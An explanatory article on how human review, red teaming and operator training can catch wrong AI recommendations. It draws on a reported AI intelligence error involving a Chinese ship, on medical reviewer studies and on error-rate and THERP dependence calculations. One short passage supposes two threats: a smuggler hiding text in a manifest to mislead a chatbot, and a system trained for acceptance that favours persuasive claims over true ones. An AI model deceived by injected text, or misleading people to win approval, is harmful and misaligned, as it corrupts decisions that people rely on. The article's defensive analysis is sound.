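# When AI recommendations are wrong: what human review, red teaming and operator training can catch

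## What the safeguards are and what they have to catch

An AI recommendation is a judgement or action that an AI system proposes to a person who can still refuse it, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a grade. Hospitals, armed forces, courts and public agencies increasingly act on AI recommendations, and some of these recommendations are wrong. Developers try to reduce errors before a system reaches its users. After that, three safeguards remain: people review the advice before it takes effect, teams attack the system and the decision process to find their weaknesses (red teaming), and organisations train the operators. These are residual safeguards, meaning that they act once the system exists and while its advice may still be wrong.

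In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a wrong AI recommendation nearly set off a clash between the United States and China. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence of events according to CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both open sources and classified signals intelligence, and it got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up its answer in the usual format for intelligence reports. Armed personnel were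 preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and halted the operation.

It is not known why officials checked the report. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's story does not explain how the error came to light. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that officials scrutinized the report only shortly before the planned operation, and learned then that AI had helped to produce it. If a standing rule required the check, it would probably work again. But the check may have happened only because one person had a doubt, which might not happen next time.

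CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The whole account rests on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three senators then asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and a strike in Iran, but according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), their letter relied on the public reports and gave no further operational details.

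### Review, red teaming and training

A reviewer must accept, change or reject an AI recommendation before it takes effect. In the ship case, the analyst was the first reviewer and accepted the chatbot's answer. The officials who later went back to the underlying intelligence were in effect a second reviewer, but they checked it late. Review deals with one recommendation at a time and is the only one of the three safeguards that can stop a specific error as it arises.

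Regulators rely heavily on human review. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe this requirement as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. They also warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it.

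Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists those means: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. The officials in the ship case evidently had the authority and the ability, because they stopped the operation. They had little time, and until they looked closely they did not know that an AI system was involved.

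Red teaming tests the system, the plan or the decision process, usually before use and then at intervals. A red team could have given the chatbot manifests whose contents it already knew. It could also have released a false AI-written report in an exercise, to see who asked where the information came from. Either test might expose a whole class of failures, but neither can stop a wrong recommendation that someone is already considering. The findings also protect people only if the organisation responds with a repair, a restriction or a warning.

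Operator training happens before operators see the AI's recommendations. It affects outcomes only by changing how they later review those recommendations, so it helps little when a reviewer has ten seconds per case.

### Four kinds of flaw

How much each safeguard can help depends on how the advice goes wrong. Some errors are scattered across single cases, in no pattern that users know of. The misread cargo looks like one of these, although no public information rules out a wider fault in the chatbot. Human review has its best chance of catching errors of this kind, but only if the reviewer has other evidence about the case. Sánchez (2026) observes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that clinicians can recognise an explicit contradiction at the bedside. A red team can estimate how often scattered errors occur but cannot predict which case the next one will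 affect.

Systematic errors concentrate on one group or one type of case. A study in the *Journal of the American Veterinary Medical Association*, reported by Vet Candy, tested a digital stethoscope with AI that flags heart murmurs. It detected murmurs moderately well in dogs but failed to do so in cats. A vet who examines one cat at a time can't tell from the device whether it has missed a murmur or the cat is healthy, because it flags nothing in either case. Sorting test results by species exposes the fault quickly, and training can then teach operators that the absence of a flag is not evidence that a cat has no murmur. The same reasoning applies to unfair treatment of a group of people. Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of what overseers monitor across many decisions, because a single decision may look reasonable.

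A third difficulty is a malfunction or gradual drift that begins after deployment, when the system has already passed the organisation's tests and its users have learned to trust it. Sánchez cites a sepsis model in hospital use that scored an area under the curve of 0.63 when outside researchers validated it. This means that the model had a 63% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The model had also lost calibration, meaning that its predicted risks no longer matched what happened to patients, and this had gone unnoticed in routine use. Sánchez treats the case as silent drift, but a poor score on outside data does not by itself show whether a model has deteriorated or was never good in that setting.

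Reviewers have difficulty noticing drift because each wrong score looks like an ordinary error. Red teaming before launch cannot find a fault that develops later. Repeating the tests helps, but a fixed set of old cases will reveal only a change in the software, not a change in the patients. To detect a change in the patients, somebody has to compare recent advice with recent outcomes. Training can at least get operators into the habit of reporting a run of odd recommendations to the people who hold the data on advice and outcomes.

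Finally, an attacker or the system's own aims may distort the advice. Suppose a smuggler hides text in a cargo manifest, and the text leads a chatbot to describe the cargo as machine parts. Or suppose training rewarded a system whenever people accepted its advice, so it learned to favour persuasive claims over true ones. Gaube and colleagues count adversarial attacks among the threats that are difficult to detect, and they consider spotting malicious manipulation part of an overseer's work.

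Unlike accidental errors, deliberate ones may have been designed to get past review, so a reviewer's record on accidental errors is likely to overstate the protection against deliberate ones. Red teaming has the best chance of catching them, because a red team searches for weak points as an attacker would. A reviewer may still catch them by checking evidence that the attacker does not control, for example by calling the port that loaded the ship.

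### Automation bias and its opposite

Even when reviewers have the evidence to catch an error, AI advice can change how hard they look. Psychologists first described this effect in aviation. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots worked with automated cockpit aids, and they gave the name "automation bias" to the tendency to accept automated advice instead of searching for evidence oneself. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) still quotes a phrase from that literature, which describes people using automation "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing".

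The bias produces two types of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a fire message, although the other instruments read normal. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when a crew misses a drift in altitude that set off no alarm, or a vet misses a murmur that the stethoscope didn't flag.

Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may well fit the analyst, though it is not known what the analyst checked. It fits the officers further along the chain less well, because they did not know that a machine was involved and were trusting a document in a format they were used to trusting. General advice to be careful with AI would not have helped them unless its origin had been disclosed in the report.

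Raja Parasuraman, another researcher on automation and aviation, argued with Victor Riley in 1997 that people misuse automation by relying on it too much and disuse it by neglecting it when it would help. Researchers on AI advice now call following wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance. Both terms describe outcomes, whatever their cause, so a reviewer who checks carefully against poor evidence and then follows wrong advice has overrelied without being biased.

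Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers took part. They corrected a grade that was too harsh less often if they thought an AI system had given it. Expertise seems to offer some protection, at least in medicine. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations from a language model lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21% when the model was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

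*Third annual transplant AI symposium* records a keynote in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described an experiment where radiologists made the opposite error. Of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays, 78% did less well than the AI model on a standard measure of accuracy, yet seeing the model's output did not improve their average performance. They gave it too little weight, which Rajpurkar's team called automation neglect. The teachers needed to be more sceptical, but urging these radiologists to be so would probably have made their results worse.

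### Two standards of success

Reviewers can therefore do harm as well as good, so an organisation has to define success. Schlicker and colleagues, who studied physicians classifying heart sounds with an AI whose performance was deteriorating, propose two standards. Oversight succeeds if the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone.

A team can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose a reviewer would get 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right without help. The reviewer catches half of the AI's wrong recommendations and rejects one in ten of the right ones (a false override). In the first row below, the AI is working well, and in the second it has developed a fault.

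| AI alone | Reviewer alone | Catches | False overrides | Together | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the reviewer alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 right | 80 right | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 | No | Yes |
| 60 right | 80 right | 20 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 60 + 20 − 6 = 74 | Yes | No |

The reviewer behaves identically in both rows. With the good AI, the reviewer sees nine right answers for every wrong one, so even a modest rate of false overrides cancels out the errors caught. With the faulty AI, the reviewer corrects many answers, but the 20 missed errors still make the result worse than the reviewer would have achieved alone. Which standard matters depends on the alternative. A hospital that might otherwise let the AI act alone should ask whether adding the reviewer improves the results, while one that might otherwise not use AI should ask whether its doctors do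 at least as well with it as without it.

Real results often look like the first row. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed patients unaided and then again with a card showing the AI's output. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. Of 800 paired assessments, 99 changed from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong. The model alone was right for 71.4% of the patients. With the card, the clinicians comfortably met the human standard but fell well short of the AI standard.

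Overall accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight, which a clinic would not. The same readers detected 75.0% of precancerous or malignant lesions, up from 53.9%, but correctly cleared 88.1% of other cases, down from 90.6%. Many clinics would accept that trade-off, although the gain in detection is based on only 34 patients and its margin of error runs from about 4 to 42 percentage points.

The wider literature shows a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) supplied the usual terms. Augmentation means the combination beats the human alone, and synergy means it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger meta-analysis by the same research group, pooled 1,955 comparisons and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI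 alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Results varied widely, and more than 90% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the averages are a poor guide to how any one group of reviewers will perform.

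## Finding out how often reviewers catch wrong advice

An organisation therefore has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that they reject or correct. In the basic test, reviewers see a mix of right and wrong recommendations on cases whose true answers the organisers already know. They also judge the same or similar cases without advice, because a catch rate is hard to interpret unless the organisers know how well the reviewers would have done alone.

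### Setting up the test

The organisers start with past cases that have a settled answer, such as X-rays of patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by later tests, and attach a recommendation to each. Some of the wrong recommendations can be the system's real mistakes, which resemble those reviewers will see in daily work. A good system may not make enough of these, so the organisers will usually have to add deliberately wrong recommendations, called planted errors.

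If the wrong advice falls mainly on the hardest cases, a low catch rate may only show that the cases were hard. To deal with this, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had 265 physicians each diagnose eight chest X-rays with advice attached, and randomly chose which two came with wrong advice for each physician. The same X-ray therefore came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others.

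Some of the planted errors should be cases where the AI fails to flag something it should have. Many experiments leave these out and so measure only commission errors, but reviewers also make omission errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which faulty prompts from cancer-detection software led readers to miss cancers that they had identified correctly without the software.

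For each case, the organisers should record the reviewer's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. They should count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. A negative consultation is a case in which wrong advice overturns a right first judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, treats this as a more precise measure of automation bias than overall errors, because it leaves out cases that the person would have got wrong anyway. The organisers also need the rate of false overrides, in which the reviewer rejects correct advice, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless.

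If reviewers produce the AI's input, the test should include that step too. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and an AI aid. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% afterwards. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few to say much about the aid itself, but a test on stored images would have missed this variation.

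Asking reviewers how much they trust the AI is much easier than testing them, but their answers do not predict what they will do. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study rated advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from an AI, yet the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

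### What experiments have found

In the best-known study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each case came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, but the researchers had deliberately made that grade wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to *Source-Dependent Deference*, inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

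The 60-point gap in these numbers is between radiologists given right advice and radiologists given wrong advice. People often cite it as proof that AI advice cut accuracy by 60 percentage points, but the experiment doesn't show that, because the higher figure isn't for readers working alone. If inexperienced readers would have graded 60% of the cases correctly without help, for example, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Sánchez classes evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing, which seems fair. Even so, the very experienced readers failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions, which matters to patients however those readers would have done alone.

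Surgeons did about as badly with a different kind of advice. Morais and colleagues showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, with overlays that appeared to be an AI's suggestions for where to cut. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, reports that the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays, a catch rate of 39%. They accepted 76.9% of the right ones, a rate only about 16 percentage points higher, which suggests that they had trouble telling right overlays from wrong ones. If they had been told to be more suspicious, they might have rejected more of both. A still frame gives a surgeon much less information than a live operation, in which tissue moves and the surgeon can look from another angle.

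In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 short written cases, 11 of which came with a wrong recommendation. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true catch rate may be slightly under half. Participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and could see that the system was unreliable. In daily use, most advice is right and feedback comes late or never. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the catch rates in all these experiments are probably higher than they would be in daily use.

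Differences between individual reviewers are hard to measure because chance alone can make equally good reviewers look different. In the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, 28% of the radiologists gave the right diagnosis on both cases with wrong advice, and another 28% on neither. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of catching each error, about a quarter would catch both and a quarter would miss both. The observed split is very close to that, so it doesn't show that some radiologists are more critical of advice than others. The 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine did worse, with 17% catching both errors and 42% neither, but this is also roughly the split to expect if each of them had a 38% chance of catching each error.

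Two wrong cases per person are therefore enough to compare groups but far too few to judge an individual. Even if a reviewer catches 10 of 20 wrong cases, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70% (95% confidence interval). A hospital that wants to know whether a particular doctor is a weak reviewer needs a long test or many months of results. Estimating a team's average takes fewer cases per person, but the team must still see a good range of errors. If ten people all miss the same trick question, the organisers learn little about how the team would do on other questions.

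### Errors that would have happened anyway

When a reviewer gives the same wrong answer as the AI, the AI may have misled the reviewer, or the reviewer may have made the mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) separated these two explanations by running the AI in every consultation but displaying its output in only some.

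Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were chosen to be hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened and suggested likely diagnoses, and the researchers randomized whether the physician could see them. Physicians saw the suggestions in 140 consultations, and the AI's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of these. The physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of the 51, or 57%. This figure alone doesn't show how often physicians deferred to the AI, because some may have made the same mistake without seeing its suggestion.

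In the other 120 consultations, physicians did not see the AI's suggestions. The AI was wrong in 47 of these, and in 19 of the 47 (40%) the physician made the same mistake anyway. At that rate, physicians would have made about 21 of the 51 errors they were shown even if seeing the suggestions had no effect. Showing the suggestions therefore accounts for perhaps 8 of the 29 matches.

Even that is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues estimated the effect of the display at 17 percentage points, with a margin of error from 3 points in the AI's favour to 37 points against it. The results are compatible with no deference, or with deference causing most of the matching errors.

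So many errors may have matched because the AI worked only from the conversation. It was given the same misleading account of symptoms as the physician, and only the answers to questions the physician had thought to ask. If the physician didn't ask about a recent long flight, for example, both would have lacked a clue to a blood clot in the lung.

Why a wrong diagnosis went through makes no difference to the patient or to the 43% catch rate, but the comparison helps in choosing a remedy. If seeing the suggestion causes the errors, the organisation can change when or how it appears. If the physicians would have made the same errors anyway, hiding the suggestion will not help, and the review needs better evidence or a reviewer who knows more. Hiding the suggestions would also have meant fewer consultations with a correct diagnosis in this trial. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses,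 and at least one was right in 75% of consultations with the AI visible, compared with 65% without. Both figures come from a study with an author at the company that makes the assistant, and the physicians working without it were not allowed to look anything up.

A simple before-and-after test has a different weakness. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 eardrum images. Three months later they diagnosed the same images again, with answers from an AI that was right about the main diagnosis in 95 of them. In 46 readings, the diagnosis was right the first time and wrong the second.

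In 33 of the 46 readings, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first diagnosis, so it could not have misled the clinician into rejecting it later. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary inconsistency, since people do not always give the same answer to the same image three months apart. In the other 13, the clinician may have given up a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice. The remedy is to have reviewers repeat some cases without advice in the second session, which shows how often they change their answers even without advice, and to have half the reviewers use the AI in the first session instead.

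### When reviewers do reject the advice

Some people readily reject AI advice, and sometimes the advice they reject is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline where staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the system display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

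This evidence is important because the staff were doing their real jobs and nobody had planted the errors. They followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, which shows that people can tell some wrong advice from right under working conditions. However, they may not have caught most of the wrong scores.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public identified objects using a guide, then received advice that sometimes contradicted them. Both groups discounted right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Participants had already committed to an answer before receiving advice, which may explain part of the difference from the mammography result.

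Specialists can be just as reluctant to change their minds. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Ten of these studies looked at how experts act on advice. In five, experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did, and the other five found no clear relationship. Jackson and colleagues also cite two trials in working hospitals where clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so the AI made no difference to patients' outcomes.

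Rejecting the AI's answer helps only if the clinician's own answer is right. In the ear study, the clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Junior residents were right in 8 of their 48 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30, and professors in 11 of 26.

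The published counts also show that clinicians rejected correct advice and then made a wrong diagnosis in at least 55 readings. The AI was wrong on 5 images, and 13 people read each of them, which makes 65 readings with wrong advice. The clinicians rejected the advice and reached the right diagnosis in 33 of these, and accepted a wrong answer that differed from their own in 16. That leaves at most 16 readings in which a clinician rejected wrong advice and was also wrong. Subtracting those from the 71 rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis leaves at least 55 in which the AI was right.

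The table shows the catch rates alongside the false overrides. In the primary care trial, a catch means only that the physician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's wrong one.

| Experiment | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons, incision overlays (STITCHES) | 28 of 71 (39%) | 23% |
| Family physicians, simulated consultations (Cusacovich and colleagues) | 22 of 51 (43%) | at most 16 of 89 (18%) |
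| Nurses and physicians, written cases (Choudhury and colleagues) | 374 of 748 (50%) | 112 of 680 (16%) |
| Ear specialists and trainees, eardrum images (Yi and colleagues) | about half of 65 | about 100 of 1,235 (8%) |

The catch rates are surprisingly similar, given how much the tasks differ. Reviewers elsewhere may catch more or less than 40% to 50% of errors, because in most of these experiments the researchers chose either the errors or unusually hard cases. But an organisation that assumes its reviewers catch 90% of errors should have its own test results to support that.

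In the ear study, as in the worked example with the good AI, false overrides outnumbered catches. The clinicians rejected about 100 right answers and corrected only about 33 of the AI's mistakes. With the AI's help they were right in 90% of readings, much better than they had been alone but worse than the AI's 95%.

### What goes with a high catch rate

Expertise in the task helps reviewers catch wrong advice. The very experienced mammogram readers corrected more than twice the share of wrong suggestions that the inexperienced readers did, and Jackson and colleagues found two further studies in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. One study in their review found the same for more self-confident clinicians. Knowledge of AI is less clearly helpful. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy.

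A reviewer's skill relative to the AI seems to matter more than seniority as such. The main evidence from before 2025 is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (no synergy, g = −0.23). The group's later, larger analysis found the same pattern.

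The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting images of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every answer it gave.

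In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. This fits the ear study, where the junior residents were the least accurate alone and had the worst record when they rejected the advice. The meta-analysis compares overall accuracy, though, and does not measure catch rates directly. It also implies that a reviewer who was good enough for last year's system may be a poor match for a more accurate one, so an organisation should repeat the baseline test when it changes the AI.

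A reviewer with information that the AI lacks has a better chance of noticing a mistake. Hotline staff hear the caller's account and can look up the family's records, which probably explains how they recognised some of the faulty scores. The Madrid physicians had only the conversation that their AI was given, and they often made the same mistake as the AI. This contrast is weak evidence at best, because the two studies differ in almost every other way. An organisation can test this directly by giving reviewers the full file for half the cases and only the AI's inputs for the rest.

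The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone but not when they had AI advice, because they relied on the advice. That reliance is helpful when the AI is right but dangerous when it is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes from conflicting studies that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

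Extra time helps little if reviewers don't use it. The ear clinicians had a minute for each image but took a median of three seconds, with or without the AI. The effort of making a correction may matter as much as the time available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. A baseline test should therefore use the real software, including any form that a reviewer must fill in to disagree.

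Finally, some errors are much easier to see than others. In the chest X-ray study, wrong advice was especially convincing when the true finding lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers are known to miss things. Another case required the physician to adjust the contrast and magnify the image. Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians are most at risk of relying too much on advice when they do not know these pitfalls or skip the extra checks.

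One overall catch rate would hide differences between types of error. The organisers can instead sort the planted errors by what a reviewer would have to do to find them: look at the screen, open another image or record, or obtain information that isn't in the file. A team might catch nearly every recommendation that names the wrong leg but almost none that rely on a mislabelled blood sample. Reading more carefully won't help reviewers catch the mislabelled samples, because the file itself is wrong and only a new sample would reveal the error.

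## Calculating how many errors will get through

In a baseline test, the organisers choose how often the advice is wrong. To predict how many errors will get through in daily use, an organisation has to combine its reviewers' catch rate and false override rate with the AI's real error rate. The errors that remain after review are the AI mistakes that reviewers miss and the new mistakes they make by rejecting correct advice.

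Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations and 2% of them are wrong. Without review, 200 errors would take effect. Reviewers who catch 60% of these errors stop 120 and miss 80. If they also reject 1% of the 9,800 correct recommendations, they add 98 errors, for a total of 178. That is only 11% fewer than without review, although the reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. If they reject 2% of the correct recommendations, they add 196 errors. The total is then 276, and the organisation would have done better without review.

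In general, if the AI's error rate is e, the catch rate is c and the false override rate is f, the share of recommendations that end in an error is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch. For a yes-or-no decision they will, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. But a doctor who sees that a diagnosis is wrong may replace it with another wrong diagnosis. If that happened in one in five of the 120 catches, 24 errors would remain and the total would rise from 178 to 202, slightly more than with no review. The formula also counts every false override as an error, which overstates the total when several treatments would work equally well.

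### The break-even rate

Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers remove more than they add. They add as many as they remove when the false override rate, f, equals ec / (1 − e). In the example, reviewers remove 120 errors and could wrongly override any of the 9,800 correct recommendations, so the break-even rate is 120 / 9,800, or about 1.2%.

Now suppose the developer improves the AI until only 0.2% of its advice is wrong. The same reviewers catch 12 of the 20 errors, and the break-even rate falls tenfold, to about 0.12%. If they still reject 1% of correct advice, they add about 100 errors while removing 12. The total of 108 is lower than before the upgrade, but more than five times the 20 errors the AI would make alone.

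The false override rates in the experiments described earlier ran from about 8% to 23%, far above either break-even rate. In daily use, reviewers probably reject less correct advice, but they probably also catch less wrong advice. Review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate, e, is greater than f / (c + f). With the ear clinicians' catch rate and false override rate, review would have reduced errors only if the AI had been wrong in more than about 14% of cases, but it was wrong in 5%.

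### Weighing errors by harm

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose the AI's mistakes are missed tumours, false overrides send healthy people for a second scan, and the hospital considers a missed tumour ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Without review, the harm is 200 × 10 = 2,000 units. With review and a false override rate of 2%, there are 80 missed tumours and 196 unnecessary scans, so the harm is 80 × 10 + 196 = 996 units. Review roughly halves the harm, even though it raises the number of errors from 200 to 276.

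When errors are weighted by harm, review can also make the total worse. Suppose an AI advises ambulance dispatchers, and its mistakes mostly send ambulances to people who don't need them. A dispatcher who wrongly overrides it may leave a sick person without help. If each wrongful override does twice as much harm as an AI mistake, the reviewers with a 1% false override rate, who cut the number of errors to 178, raise the harm from 200 units to 80 + 2 × 98 = 276.

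People will disagree about the exact weights, but they often need to agree only on whether the ratio between them is above or below a threshold. In the tumour example, reviewers correct 120 AI mistakes but make 196 false overrides, so review is worthwhile if a missed tumour is more than about 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, and few doctors would dispute that it is. Where the AI makes both kinds of mistake, the hospital should do the calculation separately for each kind and add the results.

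The US government already weights errors in food benefits by their size. It adds up the dollars a state overpaid or underpaid and divides them by the total benefits issued (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. The rate counts $100 withheld from a poor family the same as $100 paid to it by mistake, so a state that reviews payments to lower its rate may still neglect the errors that do the most harm.

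### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a second reviewer, as good as the first, checks everything the first accepted. If the two miss errors independently, the second will miss 40% of the 80 remaining errors, which leaves 32. But the second reviewer also rejects 1% of the right advice that the first let through, which adds 97 errors. The total is 32 + 98 + 97 = 227, more than with no review. On these figures, a second reviewer makes sense only if missed errors do more harm than false overrides.

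Even 32 is probably optimistic, because an error that fooled one reviewer is more likely than average to fool another. The nuclear industry has a standard way to allow for this, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Its main author, Alan Swain, developed it for the assembly of nuclear weapons and presented it in 1962. Half a century later it was still the most widely used method for estimating human error, according to *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012).

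THERP sorts the dependence between two tasks into five levels. In the table, p is the chance, here 40%, that the second reviewer would miss an error if the first reviewer had no influence on the second.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | With p = 40% | Errors left of the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 40% | 32 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 43% | 34 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 49% | 39 |
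| High | (1 + p)/2 | 70% | 56 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 80 |

The three middle equations raise the probability of failure from p towards 1, by a twentieth of the gap for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. Low dependence hardly changes the result when reviewers miss 40% of errors, but the level of dependence matters much more when reviewers are very good. If two reviewers each missed 1% of errors, one error in 10,000 would get past both under zero dependence, and about 50 would under high dependence.

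The analyst has to judge which level applies. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980 draft; final version published in 1983) advises assuming more dependence when two checks are close together in time or when the people have similar training, status and responsibilities. If in doubt, it advises choosing the higher level. One of its examples is a man who checks his own tax return. Dependence is high if he adds up a column of figures again in the same direction, and low if he adds in the opposite direction. If he waits a day, his second addition will be practically independent of the first, but he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again.

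Swain and Guttmann had no data to derive the fractions from. They considered placing the levels a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to certain failure, but rejected this because even low dependence would then give far higher failure estimates than independence. They called the fractions they chose "interim values" and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem.

*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) points out that the equations can also give impossible answers. Suppose the second reviewer is much better than the first and, working alone, would miss only 20 of the 200 errors (10%). THERP's equation for high dependence gives this reviewer a 55% chance of missing each of the first reviewer's 80 misses, so 44 errors would get through. Shared blind spots cannot explain that, because the second reviewer would miss only 20 errors alone. It could happen only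 if the first reviewer's approval made the second one less careful. Herberger and Boring would instead place high dependence halfway between independence (8 errors here) and the greatest possible overlap (20), which leaves 14 errors.

They also criticise THERP for leaving out negative dependence, where a failure by one person makes a failure by the next less likely. Two reviewers with different specialities might miss largely different errors, and fewer than 32 would then remain. Swain and Guttmann knew of this possibility but thought it rare in nuclear plants.

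### How good THERP assumes checkers to be

Swain and Guttmann also estimated how often one person fails to notice another's error.

| Type of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written material | 20% |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check that involves taking a measurement | 1% |
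| Second check of the same routine work | 50% |

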